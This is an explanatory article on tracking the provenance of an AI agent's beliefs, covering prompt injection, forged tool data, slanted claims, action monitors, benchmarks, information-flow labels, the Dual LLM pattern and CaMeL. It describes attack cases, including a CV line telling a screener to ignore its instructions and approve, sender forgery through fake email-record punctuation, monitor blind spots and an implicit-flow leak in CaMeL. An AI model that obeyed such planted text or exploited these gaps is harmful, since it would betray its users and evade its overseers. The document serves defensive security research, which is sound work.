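# Tracking where an AI agent's beliefs come from

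## How untrusted material corrupts an agent's reasoning

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model decides what to do and ordinary programs carry out its decisions. The programs the model can call are its tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides them into retrieval tools, which fetch information from web pages, files or inboxes, and execution tools, which change something by sending an email, writing a file or running a command. Strangers write much of what retrieval tools return, and some of these strangers want the agent to do things its user never asked for. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from. If an agent's software keeps or can reconstruct this record, the people overseeing the agent can check whether its reasoning relies on a trustworthy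 source.

### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most agents follow. The developer writes a system prompt that describes the tools and sets rules of conduct. The software appends the user's request and sends everything to the model, which replies with either a tool call or a final answer. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result, and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The text the model receives at each step is called its context, and it includes the instructions, the request, and any earlier actions and tool results.

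*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an agent's loop formally. At step *t*, the agent has the user's request *u* and the history *h<sub>t</sub>*. It proposes a tool call *c<sub>t</sub>*, and the environment returns an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which is added to the history before the agent chooses its next call. A misleading observation can therefore affect every later step.

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The agent fetches the page, and the model writes a summary and calls the email tool with a recipient and a body. The page's text can properly determine the body, because the task is to summarise it, but only the user should decide the recipient. Both values are in the same tool call, and the model fills them in from a context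 that contains both the user's request and the page.

### Why the model cannot tell the sources apart

Agent software combines text from many sources into a single stream. According to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the model then has no reliable built-in information about where a passage came from or how much authority it carries.

Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which work because a database engine handles commands and data differently and can keep them apart whatever the input. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model doesn't separate the two. It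 predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Developers can highlight which text is data, or train the model to give priority to its real instructions, but the underlying mechanism still makes no distinction between them. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

Text can mislead an agent without giving it a command, although much of the discussion of this weakness concerns commands. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep explicit records of changes in their beliefs. It defines a belief as an evidence-based commitment that guides later action, and uses the term as an engineering abstraction without claiming that models have beliefs as people do. In this sense, "the boss's address is boss@company.com" is a belief if it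 is in the agent's context or memory and the agent acts on it. Belief corruption occurs when an untrustworthy source changes what the agent takes to be true or what it takes to be its task.

### Three forms of corruption

In the best-known form of corruption, an agent follows an instruction it finds in the data it reads. Text planted there to change what the agent does is called prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the system approves it.

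A less familiar form leaves the task alone and forges the facts. Choi and colleagues split an agent's data into a trusted part, which the tool itself generates (the sender field of an email, for instance), and an untrusted part, which outsiders can write (the email's body). Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for trusted data, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. When the agent obeys a planted instruction, the model's output is nearly what it would have been had the attacker written in the prompt:

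LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

When the agent takes forged data for the real thing, the attacker's text lands elsewhere:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

In one example, an attacker sends an email whose body contains punctuation that looks like the end of one email record and the start of another, with alice@gmail.com as the sender. The email software holds a single message from the attacker, but the model reads two, one of them apparently from Alice. Even when the tool marks the attacker's quotation marks as plain text, which would stop an ordinary parser from misreading them, models still tend to treat them as structure. Across six models, forgeries of this sort succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in web-page code. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, planted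 instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and forged data in up to 50%. Those defences are designed to stop models from treating data as instructions, so they can miss forged data, which the model still treats as data.

An attacker does not always need to forge anything. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-running agents, describes a case where the plan follows the user's intended steps exactly but the transfer goes to a bank account the attacker chose.

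The remaining form is the false or slanted claim. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, imagine an agent that reviews scientific papers. One submission contains a sentence saying that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent's review is too favourable as a result. The sentence gives no order and does not pretend to come from anyone but the paper's author. Xu and colleagues call this a shift from manipulating prompts to manipulating evidence. Kariyappa and colleagues show that a well-placed claim can make a harmful action look justified to whoever reviews that action.

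All three can happen to the agent that summarises the web page. The page might contain an instruction to send the summary to another address, or text formatted like an address-book search result, with the attacker's address beside the boss's name. Or it might contain a false claim that a supplier has gone bankrupt, which the agent then includes in a summary sent to the intended person.

### Confusion about origin and distortion of judgment

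Qu and colleagues distinguish two failures. In attribution confusion, the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from malicious ones embedded in untrusted data. In judgment manipulation, adversarial content changes the agent's conclusion by steering its reasoning, even though the agent never mistakes data for a command. They treat the movement of data into places it should not reach, such as a password into an outgoing email, as a separate failure. Their definition of attribution confusion covers only instructions, but the forged email from Alice belongs in the same category because the agent is also wrong about who wrote it.

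The distinction matters for provenance because an accurate record of origin contradicts the agent's mistake in only one of the two cases. Software that recorded the true sender of the message can show that Alice did not write it. The paper-reviewing agent, however, can know that the praise comes from the paper and still give too high a score. A designer cannot keep the paper away from the agent either, because the paper is the evidence the agent needs to make its judgment.

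Qu and colleagues try to state precisely what sound judgment would require. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the material the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. An addition δ is irrelevant to the task if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The agent's judgment has integrity if, for every such δ,

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where ⊕ means that the attacker has worked the addition into the material. They rated eleven defences and found none that guarantees this. They also anticipate the complaint that the property is too vague to be useful, and reply that naming it at least marks out a gap that existing defences overlook. The complaint has some force. To apply the test, somebody must already know which additions leave the right answer alone. That is easy for a boast in a paper and much harder for the supplier's bankruptcy, where a careful human with only the page to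 go on would be misled too. Provenance can still help there, but only in a weaker way, by showing that the claim rests on a single source with no particular authority.

### Where an overseer can look

An overseer, whether a person or a program, can intervene at several points in the loop. Kim and colleagues survey defences at each point.

- Incoming tool results, before they enter the context. A filter can search the text for planted instructions or accept only approved sources. Attackers who adapt to a model-based filter often get past it, and hand-written rules take a great deal of work to maintain.
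- The context itself. Both the corrupted belief and the text that caused it are here, but in the flattened stream, and a reviewing model that reads the stream takes in the same hostile text as the agent.
- The proposed action, before the software carries it out. A tool call is short and structured, which makes it the easiest thing to check against the user's request.
- The record afterwards. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because an attacker will usually need several tries and the failed calls may show up first. Kim and colleagues add that finer logs detect more but cost more in storage and privacy.

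Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found that all of them had some kind of monitoring, but none had information-flow control. In information-flow control, software enforces rules about where data with a given label may go.

People can review proposed actions too, but they tire of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and an automated reviewer stopped 89%.

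That automated reviewer is an action-level monitor, which judges each proposed action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out tool results, because hostile text enters through them, and the agent's own prose, because it might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action. The monitor can often judge an action without either. For example, if a file tells the agent to post passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to, the monitor can reject the action without seeing the file, since the user didn't request anything like it.

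The drawback is that the monitor has no information about where the values in a tool call came from. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor cannot determine whether the identifier came from a query or the agent made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and accepts it to make the monitor resistant to injection. The company has since given the monitor more information about where data is going, such as whether the repository that will receive some code is public or private, but this does not show where the values came from.

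The arrangement holds up well against planted instructions. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the outside firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which pairs the monitor with a probe that scans tool results. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automated reviewer and 19.03% without it. Much of Claude's resistance comes from the models themselves, since attacks on the latest ones succeeded only 0.09% of the time without extra safeguards. But the test counted an attack as successful when it led to irreversible harm such as data theft, fraud or phishing, so it provides little evidence about agents that do what they were asked while relying on false information.

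In the emailed summary example, if the user typed the boss's address into the request, an action-level monitor can catch a substitution without provenance information by comparing that address with the one in the tool call. If the user wrote only "my boss", the address came from somewhere else, and the monitor cannot determine whether the source was an address book or the web page. A provenance-aware monitor also uses the source of the supporting information. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, the reviewer receives the name of the tool that supplied each value in the tool call, so a recipient taken from the text of an unread email stands out.

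### Measuring attacks and useful work

Most evaluations of these defences report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks, or of their requirements, that the agent completes. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but also zero utility.

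*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the test suite that recurs most often. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The suite has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. The attacker's text is placed where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as an email body or a shared file. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection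 that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

They measure utility twice, once without an attack and once under attack, where the agent must finish the user's task without any harmful side effect. They also warn that it is very easy to build a defence that beats any particular attack, so a low attack success rate against a fixed set of attack texts is weaker evidence that a defence works than the same rate against an attacker who can keep rewriting them.

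AgentDojo mostly, but not exclusively, scores what agents do. *SPILLWAY* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, lists possible harms that include an agent recommending an attacker's choice in its final answer and an agent sending injected content to a legitimate recipient. Checking where a message is going won't catch the second harm, such as when an agent emails the boss a false summary.

Researchers were still using AgentDojo in August 2026, when *StepGuard* (2026) reported results on it and on a newer suite called AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer and more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and some of its third-party text contains instructions that help the agent do what the user wants. A defence that discards every instruction in outside data can therefore make the agent complete fewer AgentDyn tasks.

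## Labelling data and passing the labels on

A provenance-aware monitor needs software that records where each piece of data came from and keeps that record attached as the data moves. The software usually labels data when it arrives and computes a new label for everything derived from it. An integrity label indicates how far to trust the source, and a confidentiality label indicates who may see the data. Computer scientists worked out the rules for these labels decades before language models existed, mainly to keep secrets from leaking.

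### Origins in computer security

Operating systems of the 1970s could stop a user from opening a secret file, but they were much worse at stopping a program with access to the file from copying its contents somewhere the user could read. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning proposed controlling where the information itself could move. Her model gives every file or variable a security class, and specifies which classes information may move between and the class of any result computed from several inputs.

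Denning concluded that the class of a result must be at least as restrictive as the class of every input. Otherwise, a program that may not copy *a* into *c* might still be allowed to store *a* + *b* in *c*, and could copy *a* by setting *b* to zero. The least restrictive class allowed for the result is the least upper bound, or join, of the input classes. A set of classes in which any two have a join and a greatest lower bound is a lattice. In a system that holds medical and financial records, a report computed from both may go only to places cleared for both.

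Taint tracking applies the same idea while a program runs. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes a modified version of the Android phone system. The modified system marks data that an app reads from a source such as the GPS receiver or the address book, copies the mark from variable to variable as the app runs, and logs the event if marked data reaches a sink such as the network connection. In a 2010 test of 30 popular apps, the system detected 15 sending users' locations to advertising servers.

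TaintDroid can follow data from one variable to another because Android runs an app's code one instruction at a time, and each instruction specifies which variables it reads and writes. A language model computes its reply from the whole context, and the software that calls it has no comparable record of which passages affected the reply.

### Labels for an agent's data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents. It presents Fides, a Microsoft system that uses two simple lattices. For integrity, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). For confidentiality, it is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, and public data may go wherever secret data may go, but not the reverse. This is written T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to".

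Putting the two together gives a product lattice with four labels. The user's request and the developer's instructions are (T, L) by default. A public web page is (U, L), and a record from a company database is (T, H). The software computes the join, written ⊔, separately for each half of the label:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Text based on both the database record and the web page is therefore untrusted and secret, although neither source was both.

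A label can also be a set of people. For confidentiality, the set contains everyone who may read the data, and the join is the intersection. For integrity, it contains everyone who could have written the data, and the join is the union. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy may read and edit one document, while Bo, Cy and Di may read and edit another. An agent combines the two into a report:

- Permitted readers: {Ann, Bo, Cy} ∩ {Bo, Cy, Di} = {Bo, Cy}
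- Possible writers: {Ann, Bo, Cy} ∪ {Bo, Cy, Di} = {Ann, Bo, Cy, Di}

Only two people are allowed to read the report, but four people could have planted something in it. A writer set lists the people who could have been responsible, so it is more useful to an investigator than the label "untrusted".

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes how the company is building the method into its products, shows how reader sets can prevent an accidental leak, without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about those figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, any reply it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't go to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reader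 set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him without asking Alex.

All of this depends on the labels data arrives with. Some sources already label their data. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) mentions company mail servers that mark outside messages as "external", and suggests giving any unlabelled document the most restrictive label. Other labels are guesses. For example, Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely.

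Microsoft labels content from public GitHub repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels depend on where text is stored, which is not always where it came from. If a developer pastes instructions from a website into a private repository, the agent's software will label them as trusted.

Fides can also label each field of a tool result separately, so it can mark an email's authenticated sender address as trusted and its body as untrusted. The software then keeps a record of the difference between the two fields, which the forged email from Alice exploited, even if the model confuses them.

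### The labelled planning loop

Fides adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. The basic version puts every tool result straight into the conversation, and its loop works as follows.

1. The software labels the system prompt and the user's request, normally (T, L), and the conversation starts with that label.
2. The software sends the conversation to the model. The model's reply gets the join of the conversation's label and the label of the tool descriptions.
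3. If the reply is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get the reply's label. The software checks the labelled call against its security rules and runs the tool if the call passes.
4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on any stored data the tool may have read, on the choice of tool, and on the arguments. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets this label too.
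5. The software appends the result to the conversation. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label, and the loop returns to step 2.

For a tool *f* with arguments *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>*, which may read the stored items *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>k</sub>*, step 4 is

ℓ(result) = ℓ(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x<sub>k</sub>*) ⊔ ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a<sub>n</sub>*)

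where ℓ stands for "the label of".

Step 2 is the crudest part, because the reply gets the labels of everything the model read, even if most of it didn't affect the reply. Costa and colleagues do this because they have no precise way to pass labels through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls finding one an open problem and concludes that, for now, developers can only assume that a reply carries the labels of all its inputs. The assumption is safe, since any passage in the context could have affected any word of the reply.

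The table below follows the agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The user wrote only "my boss", so the agent looks up the address in a company address book, which is trusted and secret.

| Event | Label of the new message | Conversation's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The model calls the tool that fetches the page | trusted, public | trusted, public |
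| The page arrives | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The model calls the address book | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The boss's address arrives | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
| The model calls the email tool | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

The address arrives with an untrusted label, although the address book is trustworthy, because the model read the page before deciding whose address to look up, and the page could have influenced that choice. If the model looked up the address before fetching the page, the address would arrive as trusted, but the recipient would become untrusted when the model wrote it into the email call after reading the page. The same would happen if the user had typed the address into the request.

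Once an untrusted page arrives, the conversation stays untrusted for every later step of this loop, because a join is never less restrictive than the labels that go into it.

Working software already uses this rule. An experimental feature in GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to every tool call. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same rule to the shell, the program an agent uses to run commands on a computer. It combines the labels of all the files and network addresses a command may have used, and stores the resulting labels with the files so that they last into later sessions. It gives each network address a single label, so it treats a site's official documentation and a stranger's comment on the same site as equally trustworthy.

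### Label creep

Suppose the user stays in the same conversation and asks the agent to move a meeting. The request and the calendar are both trusted, and the web page is unrelated to either. But the call to the calendar tool is untrusted because the page is still in the context. Label creep is the spread of restrictive labels in this way until they block most useful actions.

It also makes the labels less informative. If every action after the first web search has the label "untrusted", an overseer can't use the label to pick out the few actions that depended on a doubtful source.

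*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a conservative join is wrong. The study examined programs from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. These programs insert values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt template and send the result to a language model. Between 12% and 14% of the values had no visible effect on the model's output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused the request. So in these programs, most of the labels that a join passes on come from values that did affect the output. A long agent conversation may well contain a larger share of irrelevant material, since it keeps old tool results that no longer matter to the current request.

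One way to limit label creep is to keep untrusted text out of the main conversation, for example by storing it in variables that the planning model can refer to but can't read. Another is to let the model read everything and then work out which parts it used.

### Finding what influenced a reply

Siddiqui and colleagues test whether the model could have given nearly the same reply from less restricted material. Let *x* be the prompt, *C* the documents in the context, and *y* the model's reply. For a less restrictive label *L*′, let *C*|*L*′ be the documents whose labels are at or below *L*′. The label *L*′ is acceptable if

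*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*|*L*′) ≤ λ

*U* is a score that rises with the probability the model assigns to the reply (its negative perplexity), and λ is the largest drop in *U* the designer will tolerate. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the software needs a single test, in which it removes the untrusted documents and checks whether the original reply is still about as likely. With more labels, it searches from the most restrictive label downwards, and in the worst case the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of documents.

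The full procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on all the documents to get a reply.
2. Search for less restrictive labels that pass the test.
3. Choose one of them and run the model again, using only the documents that this label allows.
4. Discard the original reply and return the new one with the new label.

The second run keeps the label accurate even if the estimate of influence is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. The model writes the new reply without the excluded documents, so nothing in them can reach its text. A bad estimate still makes the answer worse.

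In one example, the user asks for the population of New York City, and a web search returns one trusted and one untrusted result. The trusted result contains the answer, so the agent can reply from that alone and label its reply trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 conversations of this kind, and in 20 of them the agent didn't need the untrusted document. The procedure found the better label in 17 of those 20 cases with a small Llama-2 model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the larger one. On a harder set of news articles, the procedure improved 57% of the labels that could be improved when it used the small model, but only 39% when it used the larger one. The models date from 2023 and each search returned only two documents, so the results show that the method can work but are weak evidence about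 long conversations with current models.

Untrusted documents can still affect which label the software chooses, because it compares the alternatives with a reply the model wrote after reading those documents. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by adding distracting material until no better label passes the test. The agent would then have to keep an untrusted label and could do less for its user.

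The procedure would not help with the web-page summary either. The email's body has to come from the page, and the recipient is in the same tool call, so removing the page would make the whole call much less likely. The procedure is more likely to help with the later request to move a meeting, because the model could make the same calendar call without the page.

Newer methods try to measure influence without generating a second reply. *GIF* (2026) makes tiny changes to the model's internal representation of each passage and measures how much the output probabilities shift. Xu and colleagues show that such tests can miss real influence when the model is confident. The measured sensitivity contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the word the model chose, and this factor is close to zero when *p* is close to one. A document could settle a yes-or-no decision so firmly that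 small changes to it make no measurable difference. Confident outputs are common. For one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, the alternatives had a combined probability below 1%.

Removing passages one at a time has a different weakness. If two pages contain the same fact, removing either one doesn't change the reply, so neither appears to have mattered. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by generating a new reply from the trusted page, but a system that keeps the original reply and only changes its label does not.

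Sightline keeps the original reply. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output and measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text to produce each new word. A model can attend strongly to a passage without using it, so Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that indicate use. They set its threshold on labelled examples to limit how often it misses an influence. With the limit at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of influences and cleared between 44% and 66% of the inputs whose labels a conservative join would have passed on unnecessarily. In tests on an agent, it removed about half of the label creep and let no attack through a rule against untrusted actions.

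Mistakes matter more here than in the procedure with a second run. When Sightline misses an influence, text that an untrusted source helped to shape loses its warning label. The 1% limit is an average, and it holds only if the inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker has a strong incentive to write text that doesn't resemble them. Developers who need a firm guarantee have to either do the second run or accept the label creep.

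### What tracking guarantees about secrets

Even a tracker that never drops a label can let information escape. Denning gave a one-line example:

if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0

Suppose a program changes *b* if *a* is zero and otherwise leaves it alone. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was zero, although the program never copied *a* anywhere. They can tell even if the assignment didn't run, since an unchanged *b* means that *a* was not zero. Denning called this an implicit flow. In an explicit flow, the program directly transfers data, or something computed from it, to another place.

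Two security properties correspond to this distinction. Take two versions of the data an agent's tools can reach, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, that have the same public contents but may contain different secrets. Write this as *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>. Non-interference requires that the agent's run leave the public contents the same in both cases:

if *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, then run(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> run(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

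An observer of the public data then learns nothing about the secrets. Explicit secrecy asks for less. Let *g* be the combined effect of the particular steps that the agent took when it started from *d*<sub>1</sub>. The requirement is that these same steps would have had the same public effect with different secrets:

if *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, then *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

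The definition does not depend on whether the agent would have taken the same steps if it had started from *d*<sub>2</sub>. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed the property in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) because taint tracking was widely used and nobody had stated clearly what it guaranteed.

Fides guarantees explicit secrecy. When the agent copies or summarises a secret, the joins in the loop carry the secret label along, and the check before each tool call can stop a value with that label from going to a public destination. The agent's choice of actions can still leak information. For example, an agent might read a private calendar and, if the user is abroad, call a tool that takes no arguments and switches on a public "away" notice. The call contains no secret value for the software to catch, but anyone can learn something about the calendar from whether the notice is on.

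Costa and colleagues accept this leak because they consider non-interference too restrictive. It would essentially forbid an agent that had read anything secret from using any tool with public effects. They note that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise. Enck and colleagues were reassured by the thought that an app which uses implicit flows to avoid detection reveals its malicious intent. This is less reassuring for agents, which routinely choose actions based on private data when they are working as intended.

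Stronger tracking is possible but easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in CaMeL, an agent design in which a model writes its plan as a program. CaMeL tracks secrets through conditions, but it raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. Suppose that two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, start as true, and an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold. The program sets *tmp* to false if the balance is above the threshold. It then sets *rich* to false if *tmp* is still true. When the balance is high, *tmp* is false and the program skips the second assignment, so *rich* remains true and keeps its public label. An email sent only if *rich* is true therefore reveals the secret, even though every label that CaMeL checks looks harmless.

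Garby and colleagues also designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a form of non-interference for every program written in it. Because models are random, the theorem concerns the probabilities of public outcomes, and it doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. They then built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the tracking always on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's security checks turned off, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. This is evidence that non-interference can be practical for agents, although it comes from only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

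### Whether untrusted text influenced a decision

Explicit secrecy guarantees limits on who learns what, but it doesn't protect against belief corruption. For example, an agent that reads a false claim on a public web page and emails it to the boss has leaked no secret. An overseer worried about corrupted reasoning needs the integrity half of the label, and mainly needs to watch the agent's choice of action, because a prompt injection usually works by changing that choice.

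In step 3 of the labelled loop, the decision to use a particular tool gets the label of everything the model had read, as the arguments do. When the agent calls the email tool after reading the page, the software records that untrusted text could have prompted the call, even if every argument came from elsewhere.

Designs that run a plan as a program need another label to track which data determined whether a step ran. Denning describes an early machine by J. S. Fenton that attached a security class to the program's current position and raised it whenever the program entered a branch that depended on restricted data. *SPA* adds a similar label to the join at every step of an agent's plan. If a step runs only because an untrusted value met some condition, its output is therefore untrusted even when all its inputs were trusted.

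An integrity label records that untrusted text could have influenced a decision, not that it did. The email about the supplier's bankruptcy would have the same label if the claim were true. The label gives the overseer a warning, but they still have to check whether the claim is correct. If there are only two integrity values, the label doesn't identify which page to check.

The label also has no effect unless something checks it. By default, Fides treats answers to the user as inconsequential and applies its rules only to tool calls, although Costa and colleagues note that designers can check answers as well. If the user had asked for the summary on screen instead of by email, the false claim would have reached them, correctly labelled "untrusted" but unchecked. Rules on tool calls also miss cases where a page persuades an agent not to act. If the agent reads that the supplier has gone bankrupt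 and decides not to order, there is no tool call to check.

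## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

In the labelled planning loop, every action after the web page arrives is labelled untrusted, because the model that chooses the actions has read the page. A designer can avoid this by dividing the work between two models. The planning model chooses the agent's actions and never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text for the planning model but has no tools.

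### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed this division for assistants that handle a user's email and files. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, sits between the two models. It runs the tools, stores their results in variables, and gives the planning model only the variables' names. To have a stored text processed, the planning model writes a request that contains the variable's name. The controller replaces the name with the text, sends the request to the quarantined model, and stores the answer in another variable.

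Under this pattern, the agent that emails a summary of a web page to the user's boss could work as follows.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and calls the tool that fetches the page. The controller stores the page in a variable called *page* and reports only that the call succeeded.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of *page*. The quarantined model reads the real text and writes a summary, which the controller stores as *summary*.
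3. The planning model looks up the boss in the company address book, and the controller stores the address as *boss*.
4. The planning model calls the email tool with *boss* as the recipient and *summary* as the body. The controller fills in both values and sends the email.

If the page contains an instruction to send the summary to another address, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't call the email tool. The worst it can do is write bad text into *summary*. A forged address-book entry on the page also fails, because the recipient comes from the real address book. The false claim about the supplier's bankruptcy still reaches the boss, because an accurate summary of the page would include it.

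Willison makes one exception to the rule that the planning model never receives the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planning model. Most later designs build on this exception.

He nevertheless called his proposal "pretty bad". Such an assistant is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. An attacker can also target the user. For example, a summary on the user's screen might contain encoded private data and a request to paste it into a website.

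### A sound plan with a false address

Two years later, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind had pointed out in the pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planning model plans to find the notes, extract the address and the name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to do the extracting, so anyone who can plant text in the notes may be able to make it return a different address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though every step ran as planned.

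*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if the planning model alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. It has data-flow security if untrusted text can't manipulate the values passed to those tools or used to evaluate the conditions. The Dual LLM pattern guarantees only control-flow integrity. It protects the agent's belief about what its task is, but the agent can still act on a false belief about Bob's address.

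### CaMeL and the plan written as code

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python. For the web-page task, the program might look like this:

```
page = fetch_page(link)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this page", page)
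boss = find_contact("my boss")
send_email(recipient=boss, body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter records that dependency too. In this example, *summary* derives from the web page and *boss* from the address book.

The interpreter then checks the tags against a rule before it runs a tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, these rules are Python functions. A rule for the email tool might require a recipient from a trusted source but allow a body from any source. The email to the boss would pass. In Bob's case, the recipient comes from the meeting notes, so the interpreter would block the call or ask the user to approve the address.

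The basic labelled loop could not make this distinction, because it gave both values the same label. CaMeL's record is also more useful to an overseer, because it shows which page the body came from. An overseer who doubts the summary can check that page.

Inside a call to the quarantined model, the record is as coarse as in the labelled loop. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which checks its proofs by computer, gives an example in which a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and has access to the user's private notes. Without tags, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. With tags, the reply counts as private because one of its inputs is private, so the interpreter never sends it, however the model behaves and even if the reply uses nothing from the notes. A refused call can still leak information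 about the notes if the attacker can see its arguments, but not if they can see only the tool's name.

CaMeL also helps protect privacy. The company that runs the planning model sees the request but never the emails or files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents. If one agent reads a poisoned database entry and reports it to another, both treat the entry as untrusted data, and neither changes its plan because of it.

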